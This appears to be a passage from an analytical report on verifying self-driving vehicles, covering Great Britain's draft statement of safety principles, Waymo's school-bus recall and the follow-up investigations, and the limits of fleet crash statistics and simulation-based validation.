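These rules require evidence of compliance with traffic law and let the developer decide how to check it, so a developer may find formulas useful. However, satisfying a set of formulas is not enough for approval under any of these rules.

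### Could a program check the British principles?

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. According to an article on Mondaq, the Secretary of State must take particular account of a statement of safety principles when deciding this, and must later assess each year how far the fleet's performance is consistent with that statement.

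The government published a draft with ten principles on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September. The department is analysing the responses, and the final statement needs Parliament's approval, as the trade association techUK notes in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The government aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, a pilot scheme allows some driverless vehicles on public roads, according to another article on Mondaq.

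The next table lists six of the ten principles, as summarised by the National Law Review (2026), and suggests a part of each that a formula could express.

| Draft principle | A part that a formula could check | What the formula leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Never enter a junction on a red light. | How to set limits for words such as "reasonable" |
| Respond to hazards proactively | Start braking within a set time after a pedestrian becomes visible. | Which hidden hazards a driver should expect |
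| Adapt to road and weather conditions | Keep a following distance calculated for wet-road braking. | Whether the vehicle estimated the grip correctly |
| Behave predictably | Signal for a set time before changing lane. | Whether other road users understand the vehicle's intentions |
| Operate only within design limits | Start the fallback within a set time after leaving the ODD. | Whether the vehicle notices that it has left the ODD |
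| Improve road safety for all | Nothing in a single drive | Whether risk rises for a particular group, such as cyclists |

The last principle describes a whole fleet's effect on the roads, so only injury data from many vehicles can test it. The other principles yield useful formulas, but the developer has to supply every number in them. The government chose to base the principles on behaviour rather than numerical targets. techUK supports that choice and also asks the government to judge behaviour proportionately and in context. A rulebook that ranks its rules by priority could allow for some of that context.

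The overall standard is harder to formalise. The draft requires safety equal to or better than that of "careful and competent human drivers". A test could simulate such a driver and require the vehicle to avoid every collision the simulated driver avoids, but the modeller has to choose the driver's reaction time. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 m/s), a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26.2 metres to stop. A reaction time of 0.75 seconds reduces this to 22.9 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, a vehicle that hits the pedestrian fails the test under the shorter reaction time but not under the longer one.

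The draft states that any data from human drivers should represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in Great Britain, in comparable places and circumstances. This rules out a benchmark based on an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it does not determine the reaction time.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

Driverless cars operated by Alphabet's Waymo have repeatedly broken the school-bus rule. On 22 September 2025, one approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The regulator, NHTSA, learned about the incident from the media and opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

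Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its software already had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off while the bus's signals were still active. The report does not identify the prediction method as learned, but a retrained network could cause the same problem by changing the information that other components receive.

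A stopped bus with its signals on triggers the rule, but this fault occurred only when the car also classified itself as blocking a priority vehicle. A controller could therefore pass many simulated encounters that triggered the rule without showing the fault. A recording that ended as soon as the car stopped would also have missed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the recall report. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

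The violations continued, and the Austin school district counted its 20th of the school year on 1 December, CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By late January the district had documented 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

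At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause. A simulation of the driving software alone would miss this failure because it would leave out the remote assistant. A proof about a checker that accepted the assistant's answers would have to assume they were correct.

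In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

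Violations continued after the update, though they may have become rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after the fix could cover nearly a year. Most incidents could therefore fall in the longer period even if the cars broke the rule in a smaller share of their encounters with stopped buses. Calculating that share requires counts of both incidents and encounters. NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing.

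### What Waymo has not disclosed about its testing

The recall report gives no details of the "successful validation" that preceded the update, such as how many school-bus encounters Waymo simulated, what counted as a pass, or whether the tests reproduced the September failures before the engineers applied the fix. It also does not describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release.

Several different gaps in testing could explain why Waymo missed the fault. Waymo may have had no suitable school-bus scenarios, or its simulated buses may never have caused the software to classify the car as being in the way. Its tests may have checked only that the car stopped, or they may have applied the right rule to suitable scenarios but included too few drives. The published explanation of the fault fits all of these possibilities, so the case does not prove that Waymo's simulator was inaccurate.

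In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to get the missing information. The agency told Waymo to describe all relevant tests and simulations, including planned ones, state the measures and criteria it used, and provide copies of related documents. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers could show which gap existed, and an outside reader would need them to judge whether the validation of the fix was reasonable.

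### Crash records of a whole fleet

When asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. In December 2025 it told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The statement did not include the mileage or specify which human drivers were used for comparison.

A fair comparison with human drivers needs data from the same cities, on the same kinds of road and at similar times of day, because crash rates vary with all of these. It also needs the same definition of an injury crash for both groups. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so they look safer than they are unless researchers correct for the missing reports.

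According to NHTSA's summary of the Atlanta case, Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. That is enough for a meaningful comparison of common crashes but much too little to establish a lower rate of fatal ones, since German drivers average 210 million kilometres (about 130 million miles) between fatal accidents.

A fleet can also have a good crash record while often breaking a particular rule. The fleet drove 2 million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. None of the known violations from the fault led to a collision, so they did not raise the crash rate, even though a child could have been crossing in front of the bus each time.

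Waymo also claims to outperform human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer said so in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, noting that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. At that rate, human drivers would have committed about 5,000 in roughly half a school year, and Waymo's cars committed about two dozen there in the same period. The cars did better than people only if they accounted for more than about 1 in 200 encounters with stopped buses. The district has reportedly reduced the number of human violations, which would raise that threshold. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters a week across the country, but that figure does not show their share in Austin.

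Some comparisons with human drivers are themselves simulations. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, while its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. If the model is right, the impact had over 80% less energy than it would have had with the human driver. But a comparison that gives both drivers the same approach speed doesn't account for the possibility that a careful person would have slowed down earlier because children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

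A fleet's road record, like passed tests, is evidence only about the software version that produced it. Waymo reached 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release that introduced the school-bus fault.

Later recalls involved other unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. NHTSA (2026) also reports a recall over freeway construction zones, in which Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, which narrowed the conditions in which it had to claim that its cars were safe. This is a sensible response when road evidence defeats part of a safety case.

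A low crash rate also does not validate the developer's simulator, since the cars may drive well even if the simulator models braking or pedestrians badly. Fleet recordings can help test whether simulated and real verdicts agree if the developer recreates real encounters in simulation with the software version that was driving at the time. The Austin violations would be suitable cases, since cameras on the buses recorded them. If a simulator running the August release could not reproduce the violations that the release caused, simulated drives without violations on the November release would be weak evidence that the fix worked.
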